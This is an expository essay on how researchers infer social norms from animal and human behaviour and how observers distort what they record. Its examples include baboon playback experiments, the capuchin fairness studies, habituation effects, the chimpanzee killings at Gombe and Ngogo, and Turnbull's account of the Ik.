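Playback experiments directly test what animals expect. *Primate social knowledge and the origins of language* (Seyfarth and Cheney, 2007) describes a series of them with a group of about 80 baboons in Botswana's Okavango Delta. Female baboons there take their rank from their mothers, so all members of one family outrank all members of the next, and members are also ranked within each family. In a quarrel, only the higher-ranking animal gives "threat-grunts" and only the lower-ranking one screams. Because each baboon's voice is distinctive, researchers can combine recordings of two females into a quarrel that never took place and play it from a hidden loudspeaker.

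In a 2003 experiment, Thore Bergman and colleagues, including Seyfarth and Cheney, played the sounds of three kinds of quarrel to adult female baboons. Here, B1 is the top-ranking female in family B, B2 is the next, and so on. In an ordinary quarrel, B1 threatens and B3 screams. In a reversal within a family, B3 threatens and B1 screams. In a reversal between families, C3, from a lower-ranking family, threatens and B1 screams. The females reacted more strongly to reversals between families than to the other two. The team proposed that a reversal within a family affects two sisters or cousins, while one between families could mean that a whole family has lost its place. If so, the baboons would have to classify each other by rank and family at the same time.

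An earlier experiment by Cheney and colleagues makes it unlikely that the baboons were simply reacting to an unfamiliar combination of sounds. Baboons in that experiment looked towards the loudspeaker for longer when C3 grunted and B2 gave fear-barks, which is the wrong way round because B2 outranks C3. When the researchers added grunts from A1, who outranks both, the odd combination was still there, but B2 might now have been afraid of A1. The baboons then paid less attention.

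Borgeaud, van de Waal and Bshary (2013), in *Third-Party Ranks Knowledge in Wild Vervet Monkeys (Chlorocebus aethiops pygerythrus)*, repeated part of the test with 16 female vervets from three groups in South Africa. Each female heard an ordinary quarrel and a reversal at least a day apart, while the two supposed opponents were out of her sight. On average they looked towards the loudspeaker for 4.25 seconds after a reversal and 2.61 seconds after an ordinary quarrel, a difference that chance would produce about four times in a hundred. Three of them looked longer at the ordinary quarrel. Looking time did not rise with the rank of the screamer, which counts against the simpler explanation that the vervets looked because high-ranking females rarely scream and one seemed to be in distress.

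Borgeaud and colleagues are less sure about Bergman's claim that baboons combine rank with family. The baboons reacted no differently to rank reversals within a family than to ordinary quarrels, which could also mean that they don't keep track of ranks within families. That seems a fair objection, but it doesn't change the main finding that female baboons and vervets know a good deal about how other females rank and notice when a quarrel seems to contradict it.

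This is a predictive expectation, like expecting a neighbour to leave at eight. Psychologists also use looking time to test what monkeys know about physical objects, and nobody interprets that looking as disapproval. Seyfarth and Cheney describe another playback in which a baboon who had recently been threatened heard a friendly grunt from one of her aggressor's close relatives. For the next hour she was less submissive towards both the aggressor and the relative. An animal that uses what it hears in this way would benefit from knowing about a change of rank, whether or not it thought the change improper.

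### Films of infanticide

Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues tested chimpanzees' reactions to infanticide, an event that might provoke more than surprise. Adult chimpanzees are very tolerant of infants, yet they occasionally kill them, in their own community and in neighbouring ones. The team proposed that chimpanzees have a norm against harming infants, and predicted that uninvolved chimpanzees would look longer at a film of infanticide than at other films, and would become more agitated.

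The subjects were 17 adult and near-adult chimpanzees in two Swiss zoos. They first got used to the television with a film of strangers cracking nuts and walking about. Over the next six weeks, they saw each of three other films once a week. One showed chimpanzees attacking and killing infants, another showed chimpanzees hunting and killing a small monkey, and the third showed adult chimpanzees fighting. Each film had three 20-second scenes, which played six times.

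On first viewing, the chimpanzees spent about 27% of the time watching the infanticide film, 8% watching the adult fights, and 6% watching each of the other films. The difference shrank over the six weeks but did not disappear. Novelty is a poor explanation, because killings of newborns had occurred in both zoos (two of the viewers had killed infants), while hunting was new to them and hardly interested them. Mothers' worry about their young does not explain it either, since mothers with dependent offspring watched no longer than the other chimpanzees. Movement and screaming are also poor explanations, because the films of hunting and fighting had more frantic movement and at least as much adult screaming.

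Infant screams are harder to dismiss as an explanation, because only the infanticide film had them. The team compared moments with and without screams for ten animals in one zoo. The animals looked at the screen about 3.6 percentage points more during the screams, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. That is far too little to account for a fourfold difference, and including the five seconds after each scream did not increase the effect. But this comparison would miss cases where a scream drew an animal to the television and it then kept watching for a minute or two.

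Contrary to the prediction about agitation, the chimpanzees did not scratch, yawn or pace more during the infanticide film than during the others. One female, Xindra, made 88% of the 583 threats at the screen. She directed 41% of hers at the infanticide film, but also 26% at the film of nut cracking, and moral outrage is unlikely to explain those.

Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees notice when strangers break the norm but get upset only when it happens in their own group. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and they had expected agitation under both quasi and proto norms. Fear or curiosity would explain the looking times just as well, since people slow down to look at car accidents without believing that anyone has broken a rule.

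Wild chimpanzees sometimes react to an infanticide in their own group by screaming, barking loudly or even defending the mother at some risk to themselves. However, they have a personal stake, since the killer could attack their own infants next. They also don't always react. *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees*, a review of 24 years of observations, includes a case from 2016 in which a male seized a six-day-old infant and began to eat it. Three other adult females had been in the mother's party, and nobody intervened.

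There is little evidence that chimpanzees punish on behalf of others. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues cite an analysis of 5,500 conflicts in which third parties intervened impartially 94 times (under 2%). Most of those who intervened were high-ranking, so they could do so fairly safely, and they may have wanted a quieter group. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* reports that in the largest observational study of costly punishment by outsiders, outsiders intervened in 14 of 175 observations. In an experiment described in *The emergence of human prosociality*, chimpanzees collapsed a food table when another chimpanzee took their own food, but dominant chimpanzees did not punish a thief who took someone else's, even when the victim was a relative. The punishment looks like retaliation, but this is only one experiment, and chimpanzees could have a norm about infants without having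 one about food.

### Cucumber and grapes

The best-known evidence that animals care about fairness comes from an experiment Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal published in 2003. Five female capuchin monkeys learned to hand a token to an experimenter in exchange for food. They traded in pairs, from adjacent cages where each could see what the other received. If both got cucumber, they usually traded. If the partner got a grape, which capuchins like much better, the monkey still getting cucumber became more likely to keep the token or refuse the food, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. Brosnan and de Waal took the refusals as a sign of *inequity aversion*, an objection to getting less than somebody else.

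A monkey could also refuse cucumber because it was hoping for a grape, whether or not another monkey got one. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to show the better food without giving it to a partner. Brosnan and de Waal had done this by putting the grape in an empty cage, and reported that the presence of a partner made a further difference. Some later teams found the same, others found no such difference, and several found no extra refusals at all. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* nevertheless lists positive results in a growing number of species, including macaques, chimpanzees, tamarins and dogs.

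*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses the original data from 23 of 30 eligible studies in which an animal could accept or refuse food. The data cover 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. The statistical models estimate how much a condition changes the odds of a refusal, while allowing for differences between species, studies and individuals. An odds ratio of 1 means no change.

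The odds of refusal were about 1.3 times as high when a partner got a better deal, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 1.72, so the effect could easily be zero. The odds were about 1.67 times as high (1.11 to 2.60) when better food was visible, whoever received it. At that ratio, an animal that normally refused 10% of its cucumber would refuse about 16%. In the most informative comparison, which used only trials with better food visible, the estimated odds of refusal were the same whether or not a partner got the better deal (odds ratio 1.00, 0.68 to 1.41).

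On these figures, disappointment explains the refusals and envy adds nothing. However, Ritov and colleagues planned only the first of these tests in advance, and the result is much less clear for capuchins alone. The last comparison includes only three capuchin studies, with 30 monkeys, and gives a ratio of 1.39 with an interval from 0.86 to 2.29. The monkeys in the famous video may therefore have been disappointed, but the data can't exclude a sizeable effect of the partner's grape in their species. The analysis also leaves out dogs, in which researchers have often reported inequity aversion, because most dog studies count how many times the animal obeys a command before it gives up. Including the seven studies with missing data would probably not have produced support for the envy hypothesis, since only one of them had a positive result.

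Ritov and colleagues cite studies with equivalent procedures in which humans refused more when a partner received a better reward than when the better reward was only displayed. This makes it harder to argue that the method is too crude to detect inequity aversion.

Even a clear positive result would not have shown a norm. In the ultimatum game, a standard test of fairness in people, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Refusing an unfair offer punishes the proposer and makes the outcome more equal. As *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out, an animal that refuses its food usually makes the outcome less equal, because its partner keeps the grape and it gets nothing. Better evidence of a norm would be a monkey that objected when it received the grape itself, or when a third monkey got the cucumber.

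### Morgan's canon and anthropodenial

Many comparative psychologists would have favoured disappointment as the explanation from the start. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed the principle now called *Morgan's canon*, that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. He was partly responding to collections of anecdotes about clever pets. He later added that the canon allows the higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the faculty.

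De Waal thought scientists had become too attached to such caution. In the late 1990s he coined the word *anthropodenial* for a refusal to see humanlike traits in animals, or animal-like traits in people. He argued that if two closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that the same mental process produces the behaviour in both, because they could have inherited it from a common ancestor. Otherwise evolution must have produced the same behaviour twice, by different means. Morgan's canon also appeals to simplicity, but it limits the number of mental powers assumed rather than the number of evolutionary changes.

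De Waal's argument is stronger for chimpanzees than for monkeys, which are more distantly related to humans. The ancestors of baboons and humans separated about 30 million years ago, and the ancestors of capuchins split off earlier. The argument also works only if the animals' behaviour really is like ours. The meta-analysis makes that doubtful for unequal rewards, because people react when a partner gets a better reward and the animals, taken together, don't. Chimpanzees that defend a mother against an infant-killer are better evidence for his argument.

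The canon has weaknesses too. It is often unclear which explanation is "lower", and a determined sceptic can nearly always think of another simple cue after seeing the results. If researchers applied it as strictly to people, much human norm-following would turn out to be habit and fear of disapproval. In *Human and nonhuman norms*, Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024) make the related argument that many different mechanisms produce human norms and that we share several of them with other animals. It may be fairer to compare a chimpanzee with a commuter who stands on the right of an escalator without thinking about it than with a judge. Andrews and colleagues still describe the evidence for norms in animals as "only suggestive", which seems right.

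Neither principle can replace a good control. The controls that used a third baboon's grunt and a grape in an empty cage did more to separate the explanations than any general rule about which to prefer.

Evan Westra, Kristin Andrews and a group of primatologists proposed a way to organise such tests in *In Search of Animal Normativity* (2024). They noticed that researchers disagree about which mental abilities a norm requires, and so cannot agree on what would count as evidence. They suggest looking first for *normative regularities*, patterns of conformity that a community maintains through social means, and studying the psychology later. They took the idea from research on animal culture, which had likewise moved away from strict definitions.

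Field experiments have found that male vervets who move to a new group tend to switch to the colour of dyed maize that its members prefer. They may switch only because the residents' choice is a good guide to what is safe to eat. Heyes's standard would require evidence that they switch because residents reward those who eat the local colour or punish those who don't. A researcher would have to record how residents treat newcomers who choose the other colour, and whether those who meet hostility switch sooner.

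The framework may count too many behaviors as norms. Deference to a bully is also a pattern that others maintain, in this case by biting, so researchers would still need to watch bystanders to distinguish a shared standard from one animal's power over another.

### What cannot be learned without language

A patient observer can learn what animals do, whom they treat as superiors or relatives, and which events surprise them. If she sees enough violations, she can also learn who punishes whom, and whether any animal sides with a victim in whom it has no stake. That would be enough to identify what Heyes calls implicit norms. Norms that nobody breaks are harder to detect, because there is no punishment to see. An ethnographer can ask what would happen if a man married his sister, but a primatologist has to wait for the offence or stage it.

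A primatologist also cannot infer the value behind a norm from the norm alone. The villager who attends a funeral to avoid a month of silence can at least tell an ethnographer whether the norm is about respect or ghosts. A chimpanzee that barks at an infant-killer might be protesting, warning others or just frightened, and further tests can distinguish these only to the extent that its behaviour differs between them. It is even harder to tell whether the chimpanzee believes that the others share its objection.

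Experiments on human infants, who can't be interviewed either, suggest a further test. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, tested whether 11-month-olds expect a group to treat conformists better than deviants. The infants' pupil responses indicated surprise when a group rejected an individual who had acted like everyone else, or welcomed one who had acted differently. Unlike the playbacks, which tested how baboons expect others to behave, this design tests how infants expect a group to treat those who behave differently. It doesn't require speech, so researchers could try a version with apes. A positive result would show that apes expect sanctions for nonconformity, but not that they think the sanctions are deserved.

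## How much does the observer change the group being observed?

The methods described so far assume that people and animals behave much the same whether or not a researcher is there. An *observer effect*, also called reactivity, is a change in behaviour caused by being watched. It is hard to measure because the researcher who may be causing the change is usually also the only person recording it. For example, field notes from the first day and the two-hundredth can show that monkeys have stopped fleeing, but not how they behave when no researcher is there.

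To measure how much an observer changes a group, researchers need a device that keeps recording after the observer leaves, such as a radio collar, a camera on a tree or a motion sensor. It has to work equally well with and without people around, and the animals have to get used to it too. It also has to record the behaviour that observers might affect, which most automatic devices do only crudely.

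### Capuchins with radio collars

In *Does watching a monkey change its behaviour?*, Crofoot, Lambert and colleagues (2010) tracked seven white-faced capuchins from four neighbouring groups on Barro Colorado Island in Panama between November 2004 and April 2005. By then the monkeys had seen researchers regularly for five months and had largely stopped threatening them. The monkeys wore radio collars, and seven towers could estimate a collared animal's position every ten minutes. The team compared each period when researchers followed a monkey's group with the same hours on the nearest day when nobody followed it.

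The monkeys' speed, activity and rest did not differ significantly with and without observers. They averaged 6.1 metres a minute with observers and 6.3 without, were active 56% of the time with observers and 57% without, and stood still 7% of the time with observers and 8% without. If the observers had been driving the monkeys along, the monkeys should have travelled faster, been more active and rested less with people behind them.

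This was the first direct evidence that people can follow habituated wild animals without changing how much the animals move, but the sample was only seven animals and the measurements were coarse. The system misplaced a collar by 42 metres on average, and the monkeys seemed to move only about 60 metres between readings, so much of the recorded movement may have been error. Crofoot and colleagues point out that such errors were equally likely with and without an observer. The errors therefore wouldn't create a false difference, but they could easily hide a real effect of being followed.

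The collars also couldn't distinguish a feeding monkey from one looking around nervously. Crofoot and colleagues mention this and cite research on captive tamarins in which a person's presence still affected the monkeys' activity after they stopped showing alarm. The capuchins were probably also easy to observe without disturbing them, since they live in trees, meet researchers all the time and aren't hunted.

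Researchers had also worried that a group might become bolder towards its neighbours when people are with it. The capuchins did not come closer to neighbouring groups when observers were present, but the team calls this a weak test because all the collared neighbours were also used to people. The effect should be largest when the neighbours are not used to people and run away from them.

About fifteen years after the collar study, the COVID-19 lockdown of 2020 gave researchers another chance to measure behaviour without people. It removed nearly all the researchers from Barro Colorado while camera traps along the trails kept working. *Mammals tolerate harmless human presence* (Monteza-Moreno, Giacalone and colleagues, 2026) compared April to July of that year with the same months of 2019. It tested seven main hypotheses about ground-living mammals such as agoutis, peccaries and coatis, and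 found support for two. Without people, the animals did not visit the trails more often or become more active by day, but peccaries and coatis passed the cameras in larger parties, and the animals were more often vigilant.

The comparison involves only one lockdown, and the vigilance data come from seven camera sites. If the result holds up, mammals on the island are a little more relaxed when people are around. Crofoot and colleagues had worried that observers might instead make monkeys more watchful, but their collars would have missed a change in watchfulness in either direction.

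### Baboons that keep their distance

Allan, Bailey and Hill (2020), in *Habituation is not neutral or equal*, used a more direct method with chacma baboons at Lajuma, a research site in the mountains of northern South Africa. Researchers had habituated the group by about 2005, and since 2014 they had followed it from dawn to dusk several days a week. In each trial, an observer walked straight towards a baboon and recorded how close they got before it looked up and before it moved away. The team approached each of 69 baboons 24 times, for a total of 1,656 trials.

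The baboons moved out of the way every time, and in 98.85% of approaches they walked off, as baboons do when a dominant member of the group comes towards them. They never gave an alarm bark or ran for the trees, although they still barked at workers from nearby farms, who chased them off the crops. Allan and colleagues concluded that the baboons treated observers much like a high-ranking social threat, rather than as predators or as neutral.

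That reading is fair, but the evidence for "threat" is weaker than it sounds. The team's scheme for interpreting responses lists quiet withdrawal as a sign of either a social threat or a minimal threat. Only the 16 approaches in which a baboon grimaced or gave a distress call point clearly to a social threat. People also step aside without fear when a stranger walks straight at them. Observers normally try not to walk at their subjects, but as Allan and colleagues point out, they displace animals by accident all the time.

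Individual identity was a better predictor of when a baboon would move away than the habitat, the number of neighbours or how well the baboon knew the observer. After allowing for those factors, identity accounted for about 65% of the variation in when baboons moved away. Baboons that looked up early also moved away early. Some let a person come very close, while one moved away at 15.6 metres, the longest distance recorded. To avoid every such reaction, an observer would have to stay more than 17 metres away, which is too far to see much of the detail that fieldworkers want.

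If shy animals avoid the observer, they will be missing from the observer's notes. Allan, White and Hill (2022), in *Intolerant baboons avoid observer proximity, creating biased inter-individual association patterns*, checked this with 65 baboons from the same group. An observer filmed one baboon at a time for 30 seconds, then named every baboon within 5 metres of it, within 2.5 metres, within 1 metre and touching it. Primatologists use counts like these to draw social networks, assuming that animals often close together have a bond. The team then split the samples by whether the observer had stood within 4.5 metres or further away.

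Shy and tolerant baboons were recorded as neighbours about equally often when the observer was further away, but tolerant ones were recorded more often when the observer was close. In the model's estimates for 2018, the most tolerant baboon appeared within 5 metres of another about twice as often as the shyest. Almost all the baboons, both shy and tolerant, were less likely to be touching another when the observer was near. The observer's position explains much of this. If an observer stands three metres from a baboon being groomed, its partner has to come just as close to the observer, and a shy partner may wait.

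Allan and colleagues also built a separate network from each set of samples. The two were only weakly correlated (0.14 to 0.23), and baboons with many companions in one often had few in the other. This result is less convincing than the first, because each pair of baboons had only about 26 samples at each distance. With so few, two networks might differ a good deal even if the observer had stood in the same place throughout. A fairer test would also compare two networks built from near samples. But the team had predicted the bias against shy animals, and it appeared in both years.

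Altmann's focal sampling stops observers from favouring whichever animal catches their eye, but it can't correct for animals that left because the observers arrived. In research on norms, those animals could be the bystanders whose reactions matter most. Allan and colleagues also suggest that a tolerant, low-ranking baboon might use people as protection by eating next to an observer whom its superiors avoid. Nobody has tested this. If it happens, a fieldworker could see a dominant baboon leave a subordinate's food alone and mistake its avoidance of the fieldworker for respect for possession.

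### Soap with a motion sensor inside

People can react to an observer because they know what the observer would like to see, which baboons probably don't. Public health researchers often measure hygiene by having someone sit in a home for several hours and note when people wash their hands. In *Is Structured Observation a Valid Technique to Measure Handwashing Behavior?*, Ram, Halder and colleagues tested this method in rural Bangladesh in 2007, using bars of soap with motion sensors inside. Families used the soap for several days before an observer sat with them for five hours.

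In the 45 households with usable data, Ram and colleagues found that the median number of soap movements in that five-hour period rose 35%, from 3.7 on the days before the visit to 5.0 during it. Households varied a lot. Soap use at least doubled in 22% of them, but rose by less than a fifth or not at all in 38%.

Although the sensors were out of sight, the families learned before they agreed to take part that the "special" soap would collect information on its use, according to the full project report, *Improving Measures of Handwashing Behavior* (Ram, Luby and colleagues, 2010). They may therefore have used more soap than usual even before the observer arrived, in which case the true effect of being watched is larger than 35%. In the households that had the soap for only a few days, people used it 9.0 times on the first full day and 7.6 times a day on the next two. The drop could be the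 novelty wearing off, but it was not statistically significant.

The project report also looks at which households reacted. The observer visited one set of households on the fourth day and another on the eighth. In the first set, the six most reactive households had used soap about as often as the others before the visit (3.6 times against 3.3). During the visit, they used it 4.4 more times than before, and the others only 0.2 more. Mothers in the reactive households averaged 8.5 years of schooling, compared with 4.6 in the others. An observer with no sensor would have concluded that better-educated mothers use more than twice as much soap, when on ordinary days there was hardly any difference.

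Six households is a very small sample, and because the team picked them for their large increases, chance must account for part of the gap. The link with schooling did not show up in the second set. But in both sets, the reactive households were more likely to have their own latrine, which suggests that better-off families were keener, or better able, to make a good impression. If every family used 35% more soap under observation, researchers could scale the figures down, but they can't do that when the size of the error depends on the kind of family.

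The observers also missed a lot. During the visits the sensors registered 6.3 soap movements per household on average, but the observers noted 1.8 uses. They sat in one place and could not see everything, and people probably moved the soap for purposes other than washing their hands.

*Observe Before You Leap*, a review that recommends observation for planning health programmes, accepts that reactivity is common but argues that researchers can measure it and that it diminishes the longer people are observed. Anthropologists have long relied on the same hope. Malinowski, for example, wrote that villagers who saw him every day stopped taking notice. The Bangladeshi data are too limited to confirm or refute this. An observer visited nine households on three days in a row, and soap use did not differ significantly between the first and third days, but with so few households the team had only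 a 26% chance of detecting the change it was looking for.

This extra washing distorts a measure of how often people wash their hands, but it is useful to someone studying norms, because people who reach for the soap when a visitor sits down evidently believe that the visitor expects it. The sensor shows what they do, and the reaction shows what they think they ought to do, or at least what they think an outsider expects. Those last two can be hard to separate, since the mothers may have been following a norm that their neighbours also enforce, or one that they associated only with health workers. To find out which, an ethnographer could ask whether anyone in the village thinks less of a woman who doesn't use soap. The same difficulty is likely to arise wherever people know that somebody is learning from them, including when they know they are training an AI system.

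### People who frighten off leopards

Observers can also change a group by scaring away its predators. Leopards avoid people, so a researcher who follows monkeys on foot unintentionally gives them some protection. Isbell (2018) notes that this is one reason primatologists have so little direct evidence about predation, although predation features in many theories about why primates live in groups. In ten years of research on baboons in Botswana, observers saw only three leopard attacks.

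The first good measurement came from Amboseli in Kenya, where Lynne Isbell and Truman Young studied vervet monkeys in the early 1990s. The vervets were used to people, unlike the leopards that hunted them. Mongabay's *Monkeys use field scientists as human shields against predators* (2014) reports that leopards killed more vervets when the researchers left the site, for instance to fetch supplies. According to ProSocial World's *Quantum chimpanzees*, vervets disappeared 3.6 times as fast when the observers were away, and the observers saw leopards most often in the first two days after returning. A disappearance doesn't prove that a leopard was responsible, but the timing of the sightings makes it likely.

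This leaves open whether the monkeys know that people protect them. Nowak, le Roux and colleagues, in *Human observers impact habituated samango monkeys' perceived landscape of fear*, tested this at Lajuma, where Allan and colleagues later worked with baboons. They hung buckets of food at ground level and 2.5, 5 and 7.5 metres up in the trees. In experiments of this kind, food gets harder to find as the animal eats, until what remains is no longer worth the risk of staying. The amount left over measures fear, because an animal that feels safe searches for longer.

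Samango monkeys offered food at four heights left the most uneaten on the ground, where leopards and caracals hunt. IFLScience reports that they ate more at every height when a researcher was following them, and that in one of the two groups the difference between heights disappeared. *Risk-taking in samango monkeys*, a summary of the research, suggests that the monkeys saw the researchers as protection from predators on the ground.

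Monkeys at Lajuma feel safer near people, while baboons at the same site move out of people's way. These findings are compatible because leopards stay a few hundred metres from people, so an animal that keeps only a few metres away can still benefit. A shy baboon, however, may have to choose between the perceived danger of people and the danger of leopards, and Allan and colleagues suspect that only the most tolerant animals get much protection.

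Both the leopard and the monkeys react to the observer, so standing further back or wearing dull clothes would not solve this problem. The problem matters for anyone who wants to infer social rules from behaviour, because how closely a group stays together, who keeps watch and who feeds at the edge may all depend on how dangerous the place feels. An observer who sees monkeys scattered over the ground might conclude that the group tolerates stragglers, when it does so only on days when an observer is present. The Lajuma researchers follow their baboons for four days and then leave them for three, so that the group keeps as much of its normal contact with predators as possible.

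### Bananas and killings at Gombe

Feeding wild animals is a much bigger intervention than following them, and one of the longest disputes about observer effects concerns the bananas that Jane Goodall gave to chimpanzees at Gombe, in what is now Tanzania. When she arrived in 1960, the chimpanzees fled from her. After one of them took bananas from her camp, she began to put some out, and within a few years the camp was a feeding station with dozens of regular visitors. Feeding made it possible to watch the same animals at close range for years. But Goodall also saw drawbacks, and her 1971 book *In the Shadow of Man* described how chimpanzees had started to arrive in large, noisy parties and the males had become more aggressive. Her staff cut the feeding back sharply at the end of the 1960s, but some continued until 2000.

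In the early 1970s the community split. Some of the chimpanzees settled in the south of its range, in an area called Kahama, and the rest stayed in the north, at Kasakela. Between 1974 and 1977 parties of Kasakela males caught Kahama chimpanzees alone or nearly alone and beat and bit them so badly that they died. By the end all the adult males of Kahama were dead or missing, and the Kasakela males had taken over much of the land. Until then many scientists had thought of chimpanzees as fairly peaceful.

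The anthropologist Margaret Power argued in *The Egalitarians* (1991) that the feeding was to blame. In her view, wild chimpanzees live in open, tolerant groups as long as their food is scattered through the forest and nobody can monopolise it. At Gombe, the researchers put prized food in one spot and rationed it using boxes they could open and shut, so the chimpanzees could see or smell bananas they were not allowed to have. Power thought that this frustration made them competitive and hostile, and that scientists had mistaken the result for the chimpanzees' nature. Her best evidence was the contrast between early reports from Gombe, in which chimpanzees mixed peacefully, and later ones. But the early observers saw much less, usually from far away, and could have missed rare attacks on the edge of the range.

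Gombe alone cannot show whether feeding chimpanzees bananas caused the killing, because nobody can observe what the same chimpanzees would have done without it. But if feeding or other human disturbance is the cause, chimpanzees should kill more at sites where humans disturb them more. Michael Wilson and colleagues tested this prediction in *Nature* in 2014 with records from 18 chimpanzee communities, studied for a combined 426 years, and 4 bonobo communities, studied for a combined 92 years. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which researchers had seen 58, inferred 41 from evidence such as wounds on a body, and suspected 53. They counted one suspected killing by bonobos.

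The team then compared statistical models of how often each community killed. Some models used measures of human impact: whether researchers had fed the animals, how large the protected area was, and a rating of disturbance at the site. Others used factors that evolutionary theory suggests should matter, such as the number of adult males and how densely the chimpanzees lived. Models that used the number of males and population density predicted the killings much better than models that used human impact. The community with the most killings was Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where nobody had ever fed the chimpanzees and disturbance was fairly low. There were no killings at Bossou in Guinea, where people had altered the landscape most. Most attackers and most victims were male, about two-thirds of the killings were between communities, and attackers typically outnumbered their victims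 by eight to one. Wilson and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees kill when the risk to themselves is low and they can gain land, food or mates.

Critics replied that the measures of human impact were too crude. The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson examines the sites one by one in *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (2023). He argues that a single rating for each site leaves out what people did there and when. Farmers who clear the forest next to a reserve may push one chimpanzee community into another's range years before anyone sees a killing. He also objects that the count combines observed killings with suspected ones, and that a few episodes, above all those at Gombe and Ngogo, account for much of the violence between communities. He argues that chimpanzees can kill, but do so mainly when people have made competition for food worse.

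Ferguson is right that the ratings are crude, and crude measurements make a real effect look smaller, as happened with the capuchins' collars. Eighteen communities are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. But his own approach has a weakness, because nearly every forest in Africa has some history of human interference, and a historian who looks for a disturbance before each killing will usually find one. Wilson and colleagues at least made a prediction that could have failed. Their results count strongly against Power's claim that feeding explains chimpanzee violence in general, but they don't show that feeding had no effect at Gombe, where Goodall herself thought the bananas made the males more aggressive.

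In 2018 Joseph Feldblum and colleagues studied the Gombe split by reconstructing the chimpanzees' friendships from old records of which animals had arrived at the feeding station together. The males began to separate into two clusters around 1971, during a struggle among three high-ranking males and at a time when few females were available for mating. The chimpanzees' own politics could therefore explain the split without the banana theory. But the records come from the feeding station, so the bananas may have affected which animals arrived together. Some sceptics have suggested that Kasakela and Kahama were always two communities, which the food had brought together for a few years.

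### The split at Ngogo

For decades Gombe was the only well-documented case of a chimpanzee community that split and then fought. In April 2026 Aaron Sandel and colleagues described a second case in *Science*, at Ngogo, where researchers had followed the chimpanzees since the mid-1990s and had habituated them without feeding them. The Ngogo community had nearly 200 members, making it the largest chimpanzee community ever studied.

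The chimpanzees at Ngogo had long formed two loose clusters, one in the west of the range and one in the centre, but members of both groomed, hunted, patrolled and mated together, and individuals moved between them. In 2015 the clusters began to avoid each other, and by 2018 they were separate groups with their own territories. Over the following years the Western chimpanzees repeatedly attacked the Central ones, killing at least 17 infants and seven adult males that some of the attackers had shared a community with for years.

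Sandel and colleagues suggest several causes that may have worked together. The community had grown so large that members could hardly all keep up relationships with one another, and competition for food and mates had probably increased. Several adult males died in 2014, including some with ties to both clusters. A new male took the top rank in 2015, about when the clusters drew apart. An outbreak of a human respiratory virus in early 2017 removed some of the few remaining links. The order of events fits this account, but with only one split it is impossible to tell which changes mattered, or whether the community would have divided without any of them.

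Ngogo greatly weakens the case for blaming the Gombe killings on researchers feeding the chimpanzees bananas. Researchers never fed the Ngogo community, yet former companions there also drifted apart over a few years, and one side then killed members of the other. Ngogo also counters the suspicion that feeding at Gombe had merely gathered two groups in one place, because decades of records from all over the Ngogo forest show that its two sides had belonged to one community. Both cases involved tension among males and a social network that came to depend on a few individuals.

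When observers accompany a chimpanzee patrol, they may give the group they follow an advantage, because the strangers it meets are usually afraid of people. Crofoot and colleagues could not test for this effect in capuchins. The victims in both splits, the Kahama group and the Central group at Ngogo, had known the researchers for years, so fear of people is a poor explanation for why they lost.

Human influence was smaller at Ngogo than at Gombe, but not absent. People had followed these chimpanzees nearly every day for two decades before the split, and the virus came from people. It arrived about two years after the clusters began to separate, so it cannot have started the split, though it may have helped complete it. A supporter of Ferguson could fairly say that Ngogo shows what chimpanzees do when people don't feed them bananas, but that nobody has yet recorded a split among chimpanzees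 that live without people.

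## How have observers misread a group's values?

An observer can record behaviour accurately, without having caused it, and still be wrong about what the group values. In three famous accounts, Colin Turnbull described a Ugandan people without kindness, Margaret Mead described Samoan girls who took lovers without guilt, and Solly Zuckerman described baboon society as a tyranny of the strongest. Other researchers later went back to the people, the species or the original notes and found that each account was at least partly wrong, although the best-known objection to Mead's account also turned out to be wrong.

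### The Ik in a famine

Turnbull, a British-born anthropologist, did fieldwork between 1964 and 1967 among the Ik, a small people of farmers and foragers in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda. In *The Mountain People* (1972) he reported that parents deserted their children and that relatives snatched food from one another, as Anthropology News recounts. He called the Ik "the loveless people" and thought scarcity had made their culture selfish. He proposed that the authorities round them up in groups of about ten and resettle them too far away to return, so that the culture would disappear. Mead praised the book on its dust jacket as a portrait of people "who have become monstrous beyond belief", and the Royal Shakespeare Company performed a play based on it.

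Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, accept that much of what Turnbull reported may have happened. But he also described drought and famine in 1965 and 1966, and several children and old people he knew died. His mistake was to treat starving people's behavior as evidence of their values. Townsend and colleagues compare this with the Irish famine of the 1840s, when some people apparently ate human flesh, though nobody concludes that Irish culture is cannibalistic. Distinguishing the Ik's customs from their response to famine required observing them when they had enough to eat.

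The linguist Bernd Heine spent February and March 1983 with the Ik. He found so little of what Turnbull had described that at times he felt he was dealing with "an entirely different people". He also reported that some of Turnbull's main informants were Diding'a, a neighbouring people, rather than Ik. Heine's visit was short, but it came only two years after another famine and a cholera epidemic. If hardship had permanently destroyed the Ik's generosity, he should have seen the results.

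Cathryn Townsend worked among the Ik in 2016 and returned in 2017 and 2018. She saw households share food, water, beer, clothing and money, and people often gave her vegetables or bushmeat. The Ik have a saying, *tomora maráŋ* ("it's good to share"). Of 60 people she asked, 46 said that earth spirits cause trouble for those who do not share. The Ik also told her that people should share more in the dry season, when the granaries run out, whereas Turnbull thought scarcity had made them selfish.

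Her team measured generosity with the dictator game, in which a player divides some money with an anonymous member of the community. Each of 120 adults received twenty coins, worth about a day's wage in total. The 30 who played the plain version gave away 23.3% on average, compared with 35.4% in 17 earlier studies with similar rules, mostly in other small societies. Because societies differ, the team also calculated a *prediction interval*, the range in which the average for one more society would probably fall. The Ik average was within this range, which ran from 18.9% to 51.9%.

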